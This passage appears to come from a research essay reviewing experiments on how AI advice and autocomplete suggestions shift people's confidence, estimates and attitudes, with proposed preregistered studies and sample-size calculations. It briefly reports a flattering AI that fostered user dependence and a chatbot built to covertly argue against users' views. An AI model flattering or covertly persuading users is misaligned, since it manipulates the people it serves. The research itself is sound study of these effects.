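Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, ran an experiment much like this example. Each of the 81 participants read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms, each with three possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and heard an AI recommendation, which the researchers had scripted to agree with them half the time. They then chose and rated again. When the recommendation agreed with them, they almost never switched, and their confidence rose by 0.96 points on average. When it disagreed, they switched 46 percent of the time, and their confidence fell by only 0.09 points.

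The tiny average fall combines two opposite changes. Confidence fell by 0.36 points in the 176 cases where people kept their diagnosis despite the disagreement. In the 148 cases where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The fall among people who rejected the advice contrasts with the film experiments, where people with AI were much more confident. The average change among everyone who sees an AI answer can therefore be in the opposite direction to the change among those who reject it.

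Hearing the advice may not have caused the fall of 0.36, though. People who kept their answer probably felt surest to begin with, and unusually high ratings tend to come down when someone asks again. The experiment had no group that rated twice without advice, so we can't separate this drift from any effect of the advice. People who distrust the AI are also more likely to keep their answer, and the advice gives them little reason to doubt that answer, so the fall would underestimate the effect on everyone else.

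Röthlingshöfer and colleagues regard the gap between +0.96 and −0.09 as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already thinks. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement. But an unbiased person who can switch diagnoses can end up more confident either way. If the man in our example starts out only 50 percent sure and considers the other two diagnoses equally likely, agreement should raise his confidence to 82 percent, and disagreement should make him switch and be 61 percent sure of the new diagnosis. The researchers did find a gap of similar size among people who kept their diagnosis, which is better evidence for their interpretation, but looking only at those people brings back the problem of selection.

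Other experiments also suggest that researchers should look beyond the average. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) separated changes in people's positions from changes in how strongly they held them. In their preregistered study of 304 people, 21 percent of responses flipped, 29 percent became stronger, 22 percent stayed the same and 19 percent moved against the AI. Counting only the flips would miss most of the changes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed opinions with AI systems that had different personas, and the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between personas. Yet the odds that someone's confidence fell were about five times as high with an "objective" persona as with an ordinary one (confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). The evidence that falls in confidence differed across all the personas was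 weaker after correction for multiple tests.

Showing people conflicting answers might restore some doubt. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from several AIs. In one comparison across three tasks, confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points when the AIs were unanimous and fell by about 0.2 when they were divided. If this carries over to the film questions, showing all three stored answers (monkey, falcon and dove) should bring back some of the "I don't know" responses.

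A suggestion that agrees with people can influence them even if they reject it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, a flattering AI left participants more convinced that they were right in conflicts with others. Those participants interacted with the AI, whereas people shown unasked suggestions may only glance at them. Still, suppose a writer who already favours standardised testing sees a suggestion that praises it and deletes it because she prefers her own wording. She may still take it as a sign that she is right, and move from 4 to 5 on the attitude scale. She would then count as someone who rejected the suggestion but shifted towards the AI's position, even though she already agreed with it.

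## How large is the influence likely to be, and how long would it last?

Most experiments on AI suggestions measure the outcome within minutes. If someone writing about standardised tests becomes more favourable to testing but returns to her old view within hours, the suggestion has changed little beyond a survey answer. So how long an effect lasts matters as well as its initial size, but there is much less evidence on duration.

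### After the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes once the AI is gone. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, each a grid of dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. They were given an easy rule: for half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant "positive", and for the others, a majority of light cells did. A label above each image gave the AI's verdict. In the main version, the AI was right for 50 of 60 samples and wrong for the ten in which 40 percent of the cells were dark. Participants then continued without the AI.

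*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task to test warnings. The table gives the percentage of errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | AI on | Without AI, same phase | After the AI went off | Without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35 | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| 2023, 197 people | 37 | 7 | 33 | no such group |
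| 2026, people without a warning | 35 | 4 | 24 | 6 |

About 45 to 90 percent of the extra errors remained after the AI was turned off. People who had worked with the AI also seem to have picked up a rule from it, because in both 2023 experiments they tended to classify evenly split samples as it would have, although it had never judged any.

However, these experiments measured the influence only over the next few screens. Vicente and Matute describe it as long-term, but the unaided phase immediately followed the AI-assisted one, and the whole 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes. In that experiment, people who had read a warning about AI errors had an error rate of 15 percent once they worked without the AI. The other two groups had rates of 24 and 6 percent, and neither differed significantly from the warned group.

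None of these experiments analysed rejected advice separately. A person who follows the wrong label on eight samples out of ten has practised the wrong answer eight times, so the later errors may come from accepting advice rather than from merely seeing it. The spread of the results makes this quite likely. If everyone in the first experiment in the table had faced the same 35 percent chance of an error on each of the ten samples, the standard deviation of their error rates would have been about 15 percentage points. It was 39, so some people must have followed the AI nearly every time and others hardly ever. Those who nearly always followed it could account for all of the carry-over.

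*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* also studies what happens when help disappears. In its second experiment (2026), 667 people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The control group had a sidebar of worked solutions that vanished when the assistant did, so losing a panel can't explain the harm to independent performance. But here too, people could use the help rather than merely see it, and the test came straight afterwards.

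### Drift in people's own judgments

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came closer to measuring the effect of advice that people turn down. Fifty participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI answered "more sad" for about 65 percent of the sets, when the correct figure was 50 percent.

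When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33 percent of the time. Their first answers also shifted, although they gave these before seeing the AI's answer about the same faces. They called about 50 percent of the sets of faces "more sad" before they began working with the AI and 61 percent in the last of six blocks with it.

People therefore rejected two-thirds of the verdicts that contradicted them, yet their judgments still moved toward the AI's. Glickman and Sharot didn't separate the drift after rejected verdicts from the drift after accepted ones, so the accepted third could have produced all of it. The delay was also very short, since each new set of faces came seconds after the AI's last answer.

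In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. They chose how much weight to give the AI's answer before it appeared, so nobody could accept or reject an answer they had read. One AI overstated the percentage by about 25 points. While people worked with it, their own estimates rose 2 points above their baseline, which is 8 percent of the AI's error. When 50 people in a follow-up worked only with this AI, and for longer, the bias reached 5 points. They had no other feedback on the right answer, so learning from the AI was reasonable, as Glickman and Sharot acknowledge.

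In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with pictures, participants were given no AI suggestion to accept. They chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, saw AI-generated images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then chose again. White men made up 85 percent of the AI's images. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 percent, while in a control group that saw abstract patterns it went from 28 to 27 percent. This is good evidence that exposure alone can change an answer given immediately afterwards. But participants knew that the pictures showed financial managers and then had to pick a financial manager, so some may have guessed what the experimenters expected. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of these effects last.

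### Months later

The longest follow-up comes from research on open persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), people in the UK typically spent about 14 minutes discussing a policy with an AI that argued for one side. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants in the attitude experiments, some of whom had talked to human persuaders instead, rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. About 14 percent of the effect remained, though the data are consistent with anything from 3 to 26 percent. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

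In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less sure of their political beliefs, and the effect lasted up to 21 days.

These conversations took far more attention than reading a line of grey text does. The closest evidence on brief exposure is the truth effect of a repeated claim, which shrank by four-fifths in a month. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which attitudes formed with less thought fade sooner, so the effect of an ignored suggestion might fade sooner than that of a conversation. But their own results don't confirm this. They suspected that the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think critically, yet its effect faded no faster than that of human persuaders.

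### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's own view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

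The smaller figure may not differ from zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for comparing two of them would be roughly ±0.09 standard deviations, or about ±0.05 if the analysis also used people's earlier attitudes and those attitudes correlated at 0.8 with their later ones. Either way, a lasting effect of 0.2 is very unlikely.

This is the best available benchmark for ignored suggestions in everyday use. The arguments were unsolicited, arrived while people were busy with something else, and could recur for weeks. Most experiments on AI persuasion instead ask people to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. The randomly assigned group also included everyone, whether or not they paid attention to the arguments, so the result isn't skewed by selecting people who accepted them.

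The benchmark is probably too high in some respects. A chatbot user has asked a question and wants to read the reply, while a writer may never look at the suggested text after her cursor. A reply is also long enough to include an argument. And some users may have been convinced by what they read, which amounts to accepting the advice rather than merely seeing it.

In other respects, 0.034 may be too low. An economic policy might come up only a few times in eight weeks of ordinary use, whereas someone writing an essay about testing sees dozens of suggestions about it in ten minutes. The covert chatbot also always argued against what people already thought, while a slanted autocomplete will match the views of many users and may strengthen them. Some of the covert arguments also had weeks to fade before the last survey, while the open conversation came at the end. So the 0.034 suggests that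 we shouldn't expect ordinary use to produce the half-point shift seen in the autocomplete experiments, but it doesn't contradict those experiments.

The open conversation probably had more effect, 21 points compared with 1, because people spent all of it on the policy. The difference doesn't show that persuasion works better when it is open. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an AI's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, with estimates in that direction on all 60 policy issues.

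### An estimate for each outcome

No experiment has measured the lasting effect of unaccepted suggestions, but we can build a rough estimate from its parts:

influence = effect on people who read the suggestion × share of that effect that survives replication × share of suggestions read × share that remains after the delay

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly account for both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it, since even a good message can't persuade people who don't read it.

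Take the woman's attitude to testing, with inputs that are illustrative rather than measured. Suppose an experiment finds that reading a suggestion without accepting it shifts attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Replications typically keep 40 to 50 percent of an effect, so we multiply by 0.5. If writers read half of the suggestions they don't accept, we multiply by 0.5 again:

0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075

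The effect is less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point. A randomly chosen person who had seen the suggestion would be more favourable to testing than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 52 times in 100. The shift would fall to 0.015 points after a month if a fifth of it remains, as with repeated claims, and to about 0.01 points after ten months if 14 percent remains, as with open persuasion.

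The next table does the same for all six outcomes, before any decay. The ranges are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, not confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Starting effect | Share surviving replication | Share read | Estimate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimate | 0.41 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Rated truth | 0.10 to 0.37 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
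| Liking for a phrase | 0 to 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Attitude | 0 to 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.12 |
| Topics in self-written text | 0 to 0.28 | 0.5 | already included | 0 to 0.14 |
| Confidence | −0.24 to +0.64 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.10 to +0.26 |

The figure for numerical estimates is half of 0.825, the average effect for standard anchoring, which compares people shown high numbers with people shown low ones. An AI shows one number, so its effect should be measured against people who saw none. That difference is half as large if high and low numbers shift estimates equally. Merely reading a number seems to do little, so the share here includes only people who compare the number with their own idea of the answer, and it must be lower than the share who read the number.

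For rated truth, the low starting figure comes from people who judged the claim when they first saw it, and the high one is the average over all studies. Both figures and the anchoring average are already corrected for publication bias, so shrinking them again would correct for it twice. There is no comparably reliable average for liking, so the table uses half the upper figure for truth, because both effects are usually explained by ease of processing. This estimate is little better than a guess.

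The estimate for topics starts from the odds ratio of 1.65 for self-written text in the social media experiment, which a standard conversion, ln(1.65) × √3/π, puts at 0.28 standard deviations. This figure already averages over suggestions that people read and suggestions they didn't. At the top of the final range, a topic that 20 percent of people would mention anyway would appear in about 24 percent of essays. The bottom of the range is zero because writers' own plans could explain the whole association.

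Confidence can fall or rise. The table's figures are based on a fall of 0.36 points among people who kept their diagnosis against the AI's advice and a rise of 0.96 points when the AI agreed, with an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points. A positive figure therefore applies only to someone who rejects a suggestion she agrees with.

For attitudes, the starting effect matters most. It could be zero, because the published shifts include people who accepted some text. If it is zero, the other inputs make no difference. For numbers and rated truth, where the starting effect is better established, the share of suggestions that people take in matters most. That share varies four- or fivefold in the table, and nobody has measured it well. For any outcome months later, decay could matter even more.

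Repeating a point across several suggestions can offset a low reading rate. A writer who reads one suggestion in five, each independently of the others, has a 49 percent chance of reading at least one of three and an 89 percent chance of reading at least one of ten. Seeing a claim once seems to have about half the effect of seeing it many times, so the upper end of each range is more realistic for an assistant that repeats a claim than for a single completion.

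### Do tiny effects matter when millions are exposed?

Mor Naaman remarked that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election, and his arithmetic is sound. A shift far too small to notice in any one person could decide a close vote. Suppose opinions on a yes-or-no question follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations would then change the answers of about 0.4 percent of people, or 4,000 in every million. By the same calculation, the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 standard deviations would equal 1.4 percentage points, close to the 1 point that Velez and colleagues found.

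That calculation assumes a surviving shift of 0.01. Small effects can build up into a surviving shift only if each exposure adds to what is left of the last. If every exposure adds *x* and a share *k* of the total remains by the next one, the total levels off at *x*/(1 − *k*). With *x* = 0.01, that is 0.0125 if a fifth remains each time and 0.1 if nine-tenths does. Exposure therefore has to be frequent for the effects to build up, and even this formula overstates the total, because later repetitions of a claim add less than the first.

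The drift in Glickman and Sharot's experiments built up over a session, but those participants were judging faces and dots with no other guide to the right answer, and most people have many other sources on politics. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is a more direct test of whether influence accumulates. If covert argument had added 0.03 standard deviations a week and none of it had faded, the total would have been 0.24, seven times what they measured. Either each week added very little or most of the effect soon faded.

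The shifts also have to point the same way to move average opinion. A chatbot that argues against everyone's existing view pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and if the two camps are equally large, the average doesn't change. Ordinary autocomplete continues what the writer has typed, so it will often follow the writer's own leanings. An assistant with the same slant for all its users, which is what the autocomplete experiments tested, is much more likely to move the average. A company could train such a slant into an assistant deliberately or by accident.

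Corrections or opposing suggestions may then undo the shift. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that when an AI had led people to believe conspiracy theories, later corrections reversed that belief (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Allan, Azcona and colleagues found that advice against gender stereotypes reversed people's usual bias in judging strangers, but its influence spread less well than that of advice matching the stereotypes (*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, 2025). Two assistants with opposite slants may therefore not cancel each other out exactly.

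Voters hear from many sources, but other influences cancel the effect of an autocomplete's slant only if they favour the other side or respond to the slant. Bad weather and a televised debate may each move far more votes than the autocomplete does and still leave its contribution in place.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not shown up in everyday life, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also doubts that persuasive ability easily becomes real influence. This counts against large effects but is little evidence against a shift of 0.4 percentage points, which no opinion poll would detect. Hackenburg and colleagues add that how often people encounter a message varies far more than how persuasive it is. That supports the worry about autocomplete, which can reach people who would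 never agree to a 14-minute argument. But it would be wrong to estimate the total influence by multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of users, since many of them will seldom write about politics.

Glickman and Sharot point out that even temporary effects could matter given how often people use AI. This argument is stronger when people decide while the suggestion is still on the screen. Suppose many hospitals install the same tool for estimating tumour cells, and it reads 5 points too high. Every pathologist who gives it some weight will err in the same direction, and those errors will affect that day's patients even if the influence is gone by the evening.

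## Which preregistered experiments would settle the matter?

The estimate for attitudes starts at zero because no published experiment appears to have shown people slanted text at the cursor without also letting them insert it. A writing experiment that showed the text but prevented insertion could settle whether exposure alone changes attitudes. Two shorter experiments could test numerical estimates and repeated claims, where there is more evidence.

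### Four groups of writers

Participants first answer a long survey about public issues, including standardised testing. A few weeks later they come back to write a short essay on testing. Just before they start, a computer randomly assigns each of them to one of four groups.

| Group | Text at the cursor | Can the writer insert it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | No |
| Neutral | Sentences about testing that take no side | No |
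| Display-only | Sentences in favour of testing | No |
| Full | The same sentences in favour of testing | Yes, with one key |

A neutral sentence might mention how long a typical test takes. It is as long as a slanted one, appears at the same point in the essay and stays on the screen for the same time.

The main comparison is between the display-only and neutral groups. Both face the same interruptions and reminders of the topic, and neither can accept anything, so a difference in their later attitudes must come from the slant of what they saw. This difference measures exposure-only influence, including any that works through sentences people then type themselves. The difference between the neutral and unaided groups measures the effect of interruptions and reminders, and the difference between the full and display-only groups measures the added effect of being able to accept suggestions.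 The analysis includes everyone, whatever they read or accepted, so selection on acceptance can't arise.

The suggestions should be stored sentences that appear in a fixed order whatever the writer types. The writer's text affects live completions, including how strongly they favour one side. While building their assistant, Jakesch and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 drifted towards the opinions of writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Even with this instruction, only 62 percent of the suggestions that completed a sentence the writer had begun supported the intended side, compared with 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested. Stored text is also more reliable. In the first film experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the live AI failed to respond to about 10 percent of requests, so they used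 stored answers in the next one.

A stored sentence always fits grammatically if it appears only after the writer has finished one of her own. But it isn't tailored to what she just wrote, so it may influence her less than a good live completion would. An effect of stored sentences would therefore be strong evidence that suggestions influence writers, while a null result would leave some doubt about whether better-fitting suggestions do.

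The experiment should also cover more than one topic. *Borrowed or kept?*, a study of AI help and reasoning, had people write about banning private cars from city centres and about a four-day working week, and varied which essay they wrote with AI. Participants first wrote a short unaided essay, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person's writing. A baseline essay would help here too if researchers want to know whether suggestions change what people write as well as what they think.

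### What if people ignore text they can't use?

The main objection to the display-only group is that people read suggestions to decide whether to accept them. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed described doing this: "read the suggestion, decide if I agreed with it", and accept it if so. Participants who discover that the key does nothing have nothing to decide, and may stop reading after the second suggestion. We would then learn little about real products from a null result. But another writer complained that the suggestions "just throw themselves at me", so text at the cursor may be hard to ignore even when it is useless.

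Alternatively, researchers could let everybody accept suggestions but randomly vary how much effort accepting takes. Some writers would press a key once, and others would hold it down for five seconds. Making them retype the sentence would be a bad choice, because typing it might itself persuade them. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did something similar with eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing. Sixty-five students had to justify each decision to accept or reject a suggestion, and another 65 only had to decide. But justifying a rejection makes people think harder about the text they reject, so a test of exposure should add effort only to acceptance.

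Here is how the results might look, with all shifts measured against the neutral group. When accepting is easy, 70 percent of writers accept something and the average shift is 0.45 points. When it is hard, 20 percent do and the average shift is 0.25. Acceptance has fallen by 50 percentage points and the shift by 0.20 points, so if we extend the line to zero acceptance, the remaining shift is

0.25 − 0.20 × (20/50) = 0.17

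This would estimate the influence of exposure alone among people who always had a reason to read. It assumes that the extra effort changes attitudes only by reducing acceptance, and that accepting affects people who accept despite the effort as much as it would affect those the effort deters. Neither assumption is certain. For example, having to hold down a key may annoy people. The display-only group is therefore the better main test, and varying the effort is a useful check on it. If both methods gave about 0.17, the objection would be much weaker.

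### The people who accept nothing

Principal stratification defines a fair comparison for people in the full group who accept no suggestions. It sorts participants by whether they would accept at least one suggestion or none if they could accept them. Everyone's type is set before the experiment starts, even for people who never see a suggestion, so random assignment spreads both types evenly across the groups. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) discusses the same problem in medical studies where some patients die. Comparing the survivors in each group can mislead because the treatment may have changed who survived, but patients who would have survived either way are the same kind of people in both groups.

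We can't see who in the neutral group would have accepted nothing, but we know roughly how many there are. If 30 percent of the full group accept nothing, about 30 percent of the neutral group would have done the same. This is enough to put bounds on the effect. Suppose the neutral group consists of ten people, who rate testing as follows:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5

Three of them would have accepted nothing. Their average rating is between 1.67, if they have the three lowest ratings, and 4.33, if they have the three highest. The people in the full group who accepted nothing average 3.4. The effect on this type of person is therefore between 3.4 − 4.33 = −0.93 and 3.4 − 1.67 = +1.73.

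That range is too wide to be much use, and recruiting more people won't narrow it, because the width of such bounds doesn't depend on the sample size (Miratrix, Furey and colleagues, 2017, *Bounding, an accessible method for estimating principal causal effects, examined and explained*). Information from before the experiment does narrow it. Suppose the earlier survey shows that the first five people in the list were sceptics and the last five were supporters. In the full group, two in five sceptics accept nothing, compared with one in five supporters, so the three people we are looking for must be two sceptics and one supporter. Their average must be between (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.0 and (3 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3.67, which puts the effect between −0.27 and +1.40.

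Bounds can be informative when the group is large. Miratrix and colleagues studied 3,820 students who had entered lotteries for places at North Carolina high schools that offer college courses. Among students who attended because they won a place, the share on track for college rose by about 7 percentage points. For those who would otherwise have gone to a low-quality school, the bounds on the effect were 8 and 14 points. For the much smaller group who would otherwise have gone to a high-quality school, the bounds were −34 and +1 points. People who accept no suggestions are also a minority, so we should expect wide bounds for them too.

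A practice task would help more. Before the computer assigns the groups, everybody writes a few sentences about a favourite meal, with ordinary suggestions that they can accept. The researchers can then compare the people who accepted nothing in practice across the four groups. This comparison is randomised, because nobody had seen a slanted suggestion when they did the practice task. How well it answers the question depends on how consistently people behave between the two tasks. It is also less precise, since it uses only about a third of the participants.

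### Reading, guessing and quitting

If the display-only group doesn't differ from the neutral group, we need to know whether people read the text. A few laboratories could track participants' eyes, and the rest could give a recognition test. Participants would see ten sentences, five of which were shown during the essay task, and say whether each one appeared while they were writing. If they say yes to 70 percent of the sentences that appeared and 20 percent of those that didn't, the 50-percentage-point gap reflects memory rather than guessing.

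The recognition test has to come last, because it shows people the sentences again and reveals the purpose of the study. Partly for this reason, Henderson and colleagues left out such questions during their month-long experiment on repetition. But participants sorted 91 percent of the statements into the correct topic, so they had evidently read them.

Dropping people who fail the recognition test would be a mistake, because those who read every suggestion may differ from those who don't. To learn how much reading matters, researchers can randomise it, for instance by showing some writers each suggestion for two seconds and others for eight.

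Participants may also guess what the experimenters expect. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask their main question straight after the essay, and they later asked what participants thought the study was about. Only about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, but others may have guessed and not said so. A stronger precaution is to measure attitudes in a survey that seems unrelated. A few minutes after the essay, the recruitment platform would offer every participant another paid survey, from a different university, with testing as one of thirty subjects. If several universities take part, one of them can run that survey. Repeating it a month later would show how much of the effect remains. Afterwards, everyone, including people who dropped out, should receive an explanation, as Henderson and colleagues arranged.

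A further check is to tell a few hundred extra participants that the researchers expect the suggestions to make people more favourable to testing. If their answers don't differ from those of people who weren't told, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the main result.

People may also quit because suggestions they can't use annoy them. If 95 percent of the neutral group finish but only 90 percent of the display-only group do, the people who remain may no longer be comparable. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) explains the usual remedy, another kind of bound. About 5 in every 95 neutral finishers would have quit in the display-only group. The researchers calculate the effect once without that share of the neutral finishers who gave the highest ratings, and again without the same share who gave the lowest ratings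 instead. The effect lies between the two results. The method assumes that display-only suggestions make some people quit but never make anyone stay.

Trimming works poorly when the groups lose very different numbers of people. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, had to trim 29 percent of the control group for one task, which turned an estimated effect of +0.77 into a range from −1.58 to +1.90. Preventing dropout is much better. Assigning groups at the last moment helps, because people who leave before assignment can't make the groups unequal. So does paying people to return. Henderson and colleagues paid for the first two sessions only after the second and added a bonus for completing all four. Of the 631 people they recruited, 526 took part a month later, although a lockdown may have helped.

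### Random numbers from an AI

The experiment on estimates could ask each person 24 questions with percentages as answers, such as the share of colleges that require test scores. For eight questions, no number appears. For another eight, an AI panel displays a number before the person answers. For the last eight, the panel displays a number after the person answers, and the person can then revise the answer. The assistant draws every number at random, half from a high range and half from a low one, and participants know this.

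Random numbers are unrelated to the truth, so people who aren't influenced by them will give the same answers, on average, after high numbers as after low ones. The study of pathologists lacked this safeguard. Participants also know that the numbers are random, so they have no good reason to adjust their answers towards them.

The experiments should pay participants for accuracy, perhaps 10 cents for each final answer within five points of the truth, and remind them of the payment with every question. When Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned payment only at the start, it had no detectable effect on how many answers people withheld. It did have an effect in their next experiment, which repeated the rule before every question.

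When participants answer a question before and after seeing the AI's estimate, researchers can measure how much each person's answer changes. Some of the change could come from second thoughts, but probably not much over a few seconds. In Glickman and Sharot's face-judging experiment, participants changed only 0.3 percent of their answers when the AI agreed with them. Comparing these questions with those where the AI's estimate comes first would also show whether answering first makes people less susceptible to it. If it does, designers could reduce the influence of AI estimates just by asking for the user's own estimate first.

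About 400 people would be enough. In each order, everyone answers four questions after high numbers and four after low ones, so a person's general tendency to guess high cancels out. If answers otherwise vary independently, the difference between a person's two averages has a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, in standardised units. An 80 percent chance of a significant result when the true average difference is 0.10 then takes 7.85 × 0.5/0.10² ≈ 392 people.

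This is also the cheapest experiment in which to compare AI with human sources. In an additional set of questions, the researchers could use estimates that both an AI and an earlier participant really gave, and vary only which of the two they name as the source. In *Human or machine?*, 93 percent of 60 people who edited translations agreed that they check text more carefully when they believe that an AI produced it. If they really do, an AI label could weaken the effect of a false claim but strengthen the anchoring effect of a number, because anchoring seems to depend on considering the number. The same comparison in the essay experiment would need about 6,280 people per group without a baseline measure to detect a difference if suggestions from a person shifted attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations and suggestions from an AI by 0.05.

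### Claims that come back

The experiment by Henderson and colleagues is a good template for experiments on repeated claims. They tested 240 statements in advance and kept the 128 whose truth people were least sure about.

In the new version, the claims would appear as display-only suggestions while people write in three short sessions during one week. A computer would assign each person's claims to appear once, in every session or never. Participants would rate a third of the claims ten minutes after the last session, a third after a week and a third after a month. Nobody would rate the same claim twice, because rating a claim means reading it again. More than three showings would probably add little information, since the first showing produced about half of the total rise in the longer experiment by Hassan and Barber. A separate group should rate all the claims without having seen any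 of them, because very few studies of the truth effect have made that comparison.

In a sample of 507 people, Henderson and colleagues found a gap after a month that was about 5.5 times its standard error. If people only half notice a suggestion and the gap is half as large, it would be about 2.8 standard errors in a sample of the same size. That gives roughly an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

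The team should also fix the rating scale in advance. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* counted nineteen different measures of truth, and some papers switched between measures without explanation. Choosing among them afterwards would give the team many chances to find an effect. Ye and colleagues had some concerns about bias in 139 of their 182 studies, mainly because so few were preregistered.

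### How many writers?

The essay experiment needs many more people, because each person gives only one main answer after seeing one kind of suggestion. For two equal groups and a two-sided 5 percent test, 80 percent power requires about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

people per group. The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the power, and halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

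Because of the survey before the experiment, far fewer participants are needed. If people's earlier and later attitudes correlate at *r*, the earlier ones account for a share *r*² of the variation in the later ones. Only the remaining variation adds noise, so the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, an experiment that would have needed 1,570 people needs 1,570 × 0.36, or about 565.

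| Aim | People per group, no baseline | Baseline correlated at 0.6 | Baseline correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect *d* = 0.20 | 393 | 251 | 141 |
| Detect *d* = 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,005 | 565 |
| Detect *d* = 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,019 | 2,260 |
| Rule out effects beyond ±0.10 | 1,713 | 1,096 | 617 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for a single five-point question, since people waver between neighbouring answers. Averaging several questions about testing should bring the correlation closer to 0.8, but planning for 0.6 would be safer.

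The last row of the table is for an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests, one against each limit. It succeeds if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the number of people per group as 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)²/0.10², or about 1,713, if the true effect is exactly zero.

Researchers often skip this step. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied only on a nonsignificant result. He also discusses a claim similar to those in social priming studies, that exposure to organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The original effect was 0.81. A replication with 184 people found practically no difference, and an equivalence test ruled out effects beyond ±0.48. That is strong evidence against the original figure, but the replication was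 too small to rule out an effect of 0.2, which would be large for an ignored suggestion.

Even a careful plan can fall short here. Henderson and colleagues specified an equivalence test in case the truth effect seemed not to change over time. They calculated that, with their narrower limits, it would have only a 37 percent chance of succeeding even if there was no change at all. (They never needed it, because the effect clearly declined.)

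Researchers could gain statistical power without recruiting more people by randomising the direction of the slant, so that half of the display-only group sees arguments for testing and half sees arguments against it. If the two slants shift attitudes by 0.10 in opposite directions, the halves differ by 0.20. Detecting that difference without a baseline takes 393 people in each half, instead of 1,570 per group. Researchers would still need the neutral group to check whether both slants work equally well.

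### Who should run it?

A sensible size for the essay experiment is 1,100 people per group, or 4,400 in total, which is just enough for the equivalence test if the baseline correlates at 0.6. Twenty-two laboratories could each contribute 200 people. At the $15 an hour that Jakesch and colleagues paid, and about 20 minutes per person, participants would cost roughly $22,000, which one well-funded team could afford.

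Several independent teams would still be better. In social priming, the only successful close replications came from teams that included an original author. The researchers who discovered the autocomplete effect should help write the plan, as Dijksterhuis did for the professor experiment, but other people should collect and analyse the data. Independent teams can start from the 2023 experiment, whose materials, code and data are public. With many laboratories, the result also won't depend on one group's software or one country's opinions about testing.

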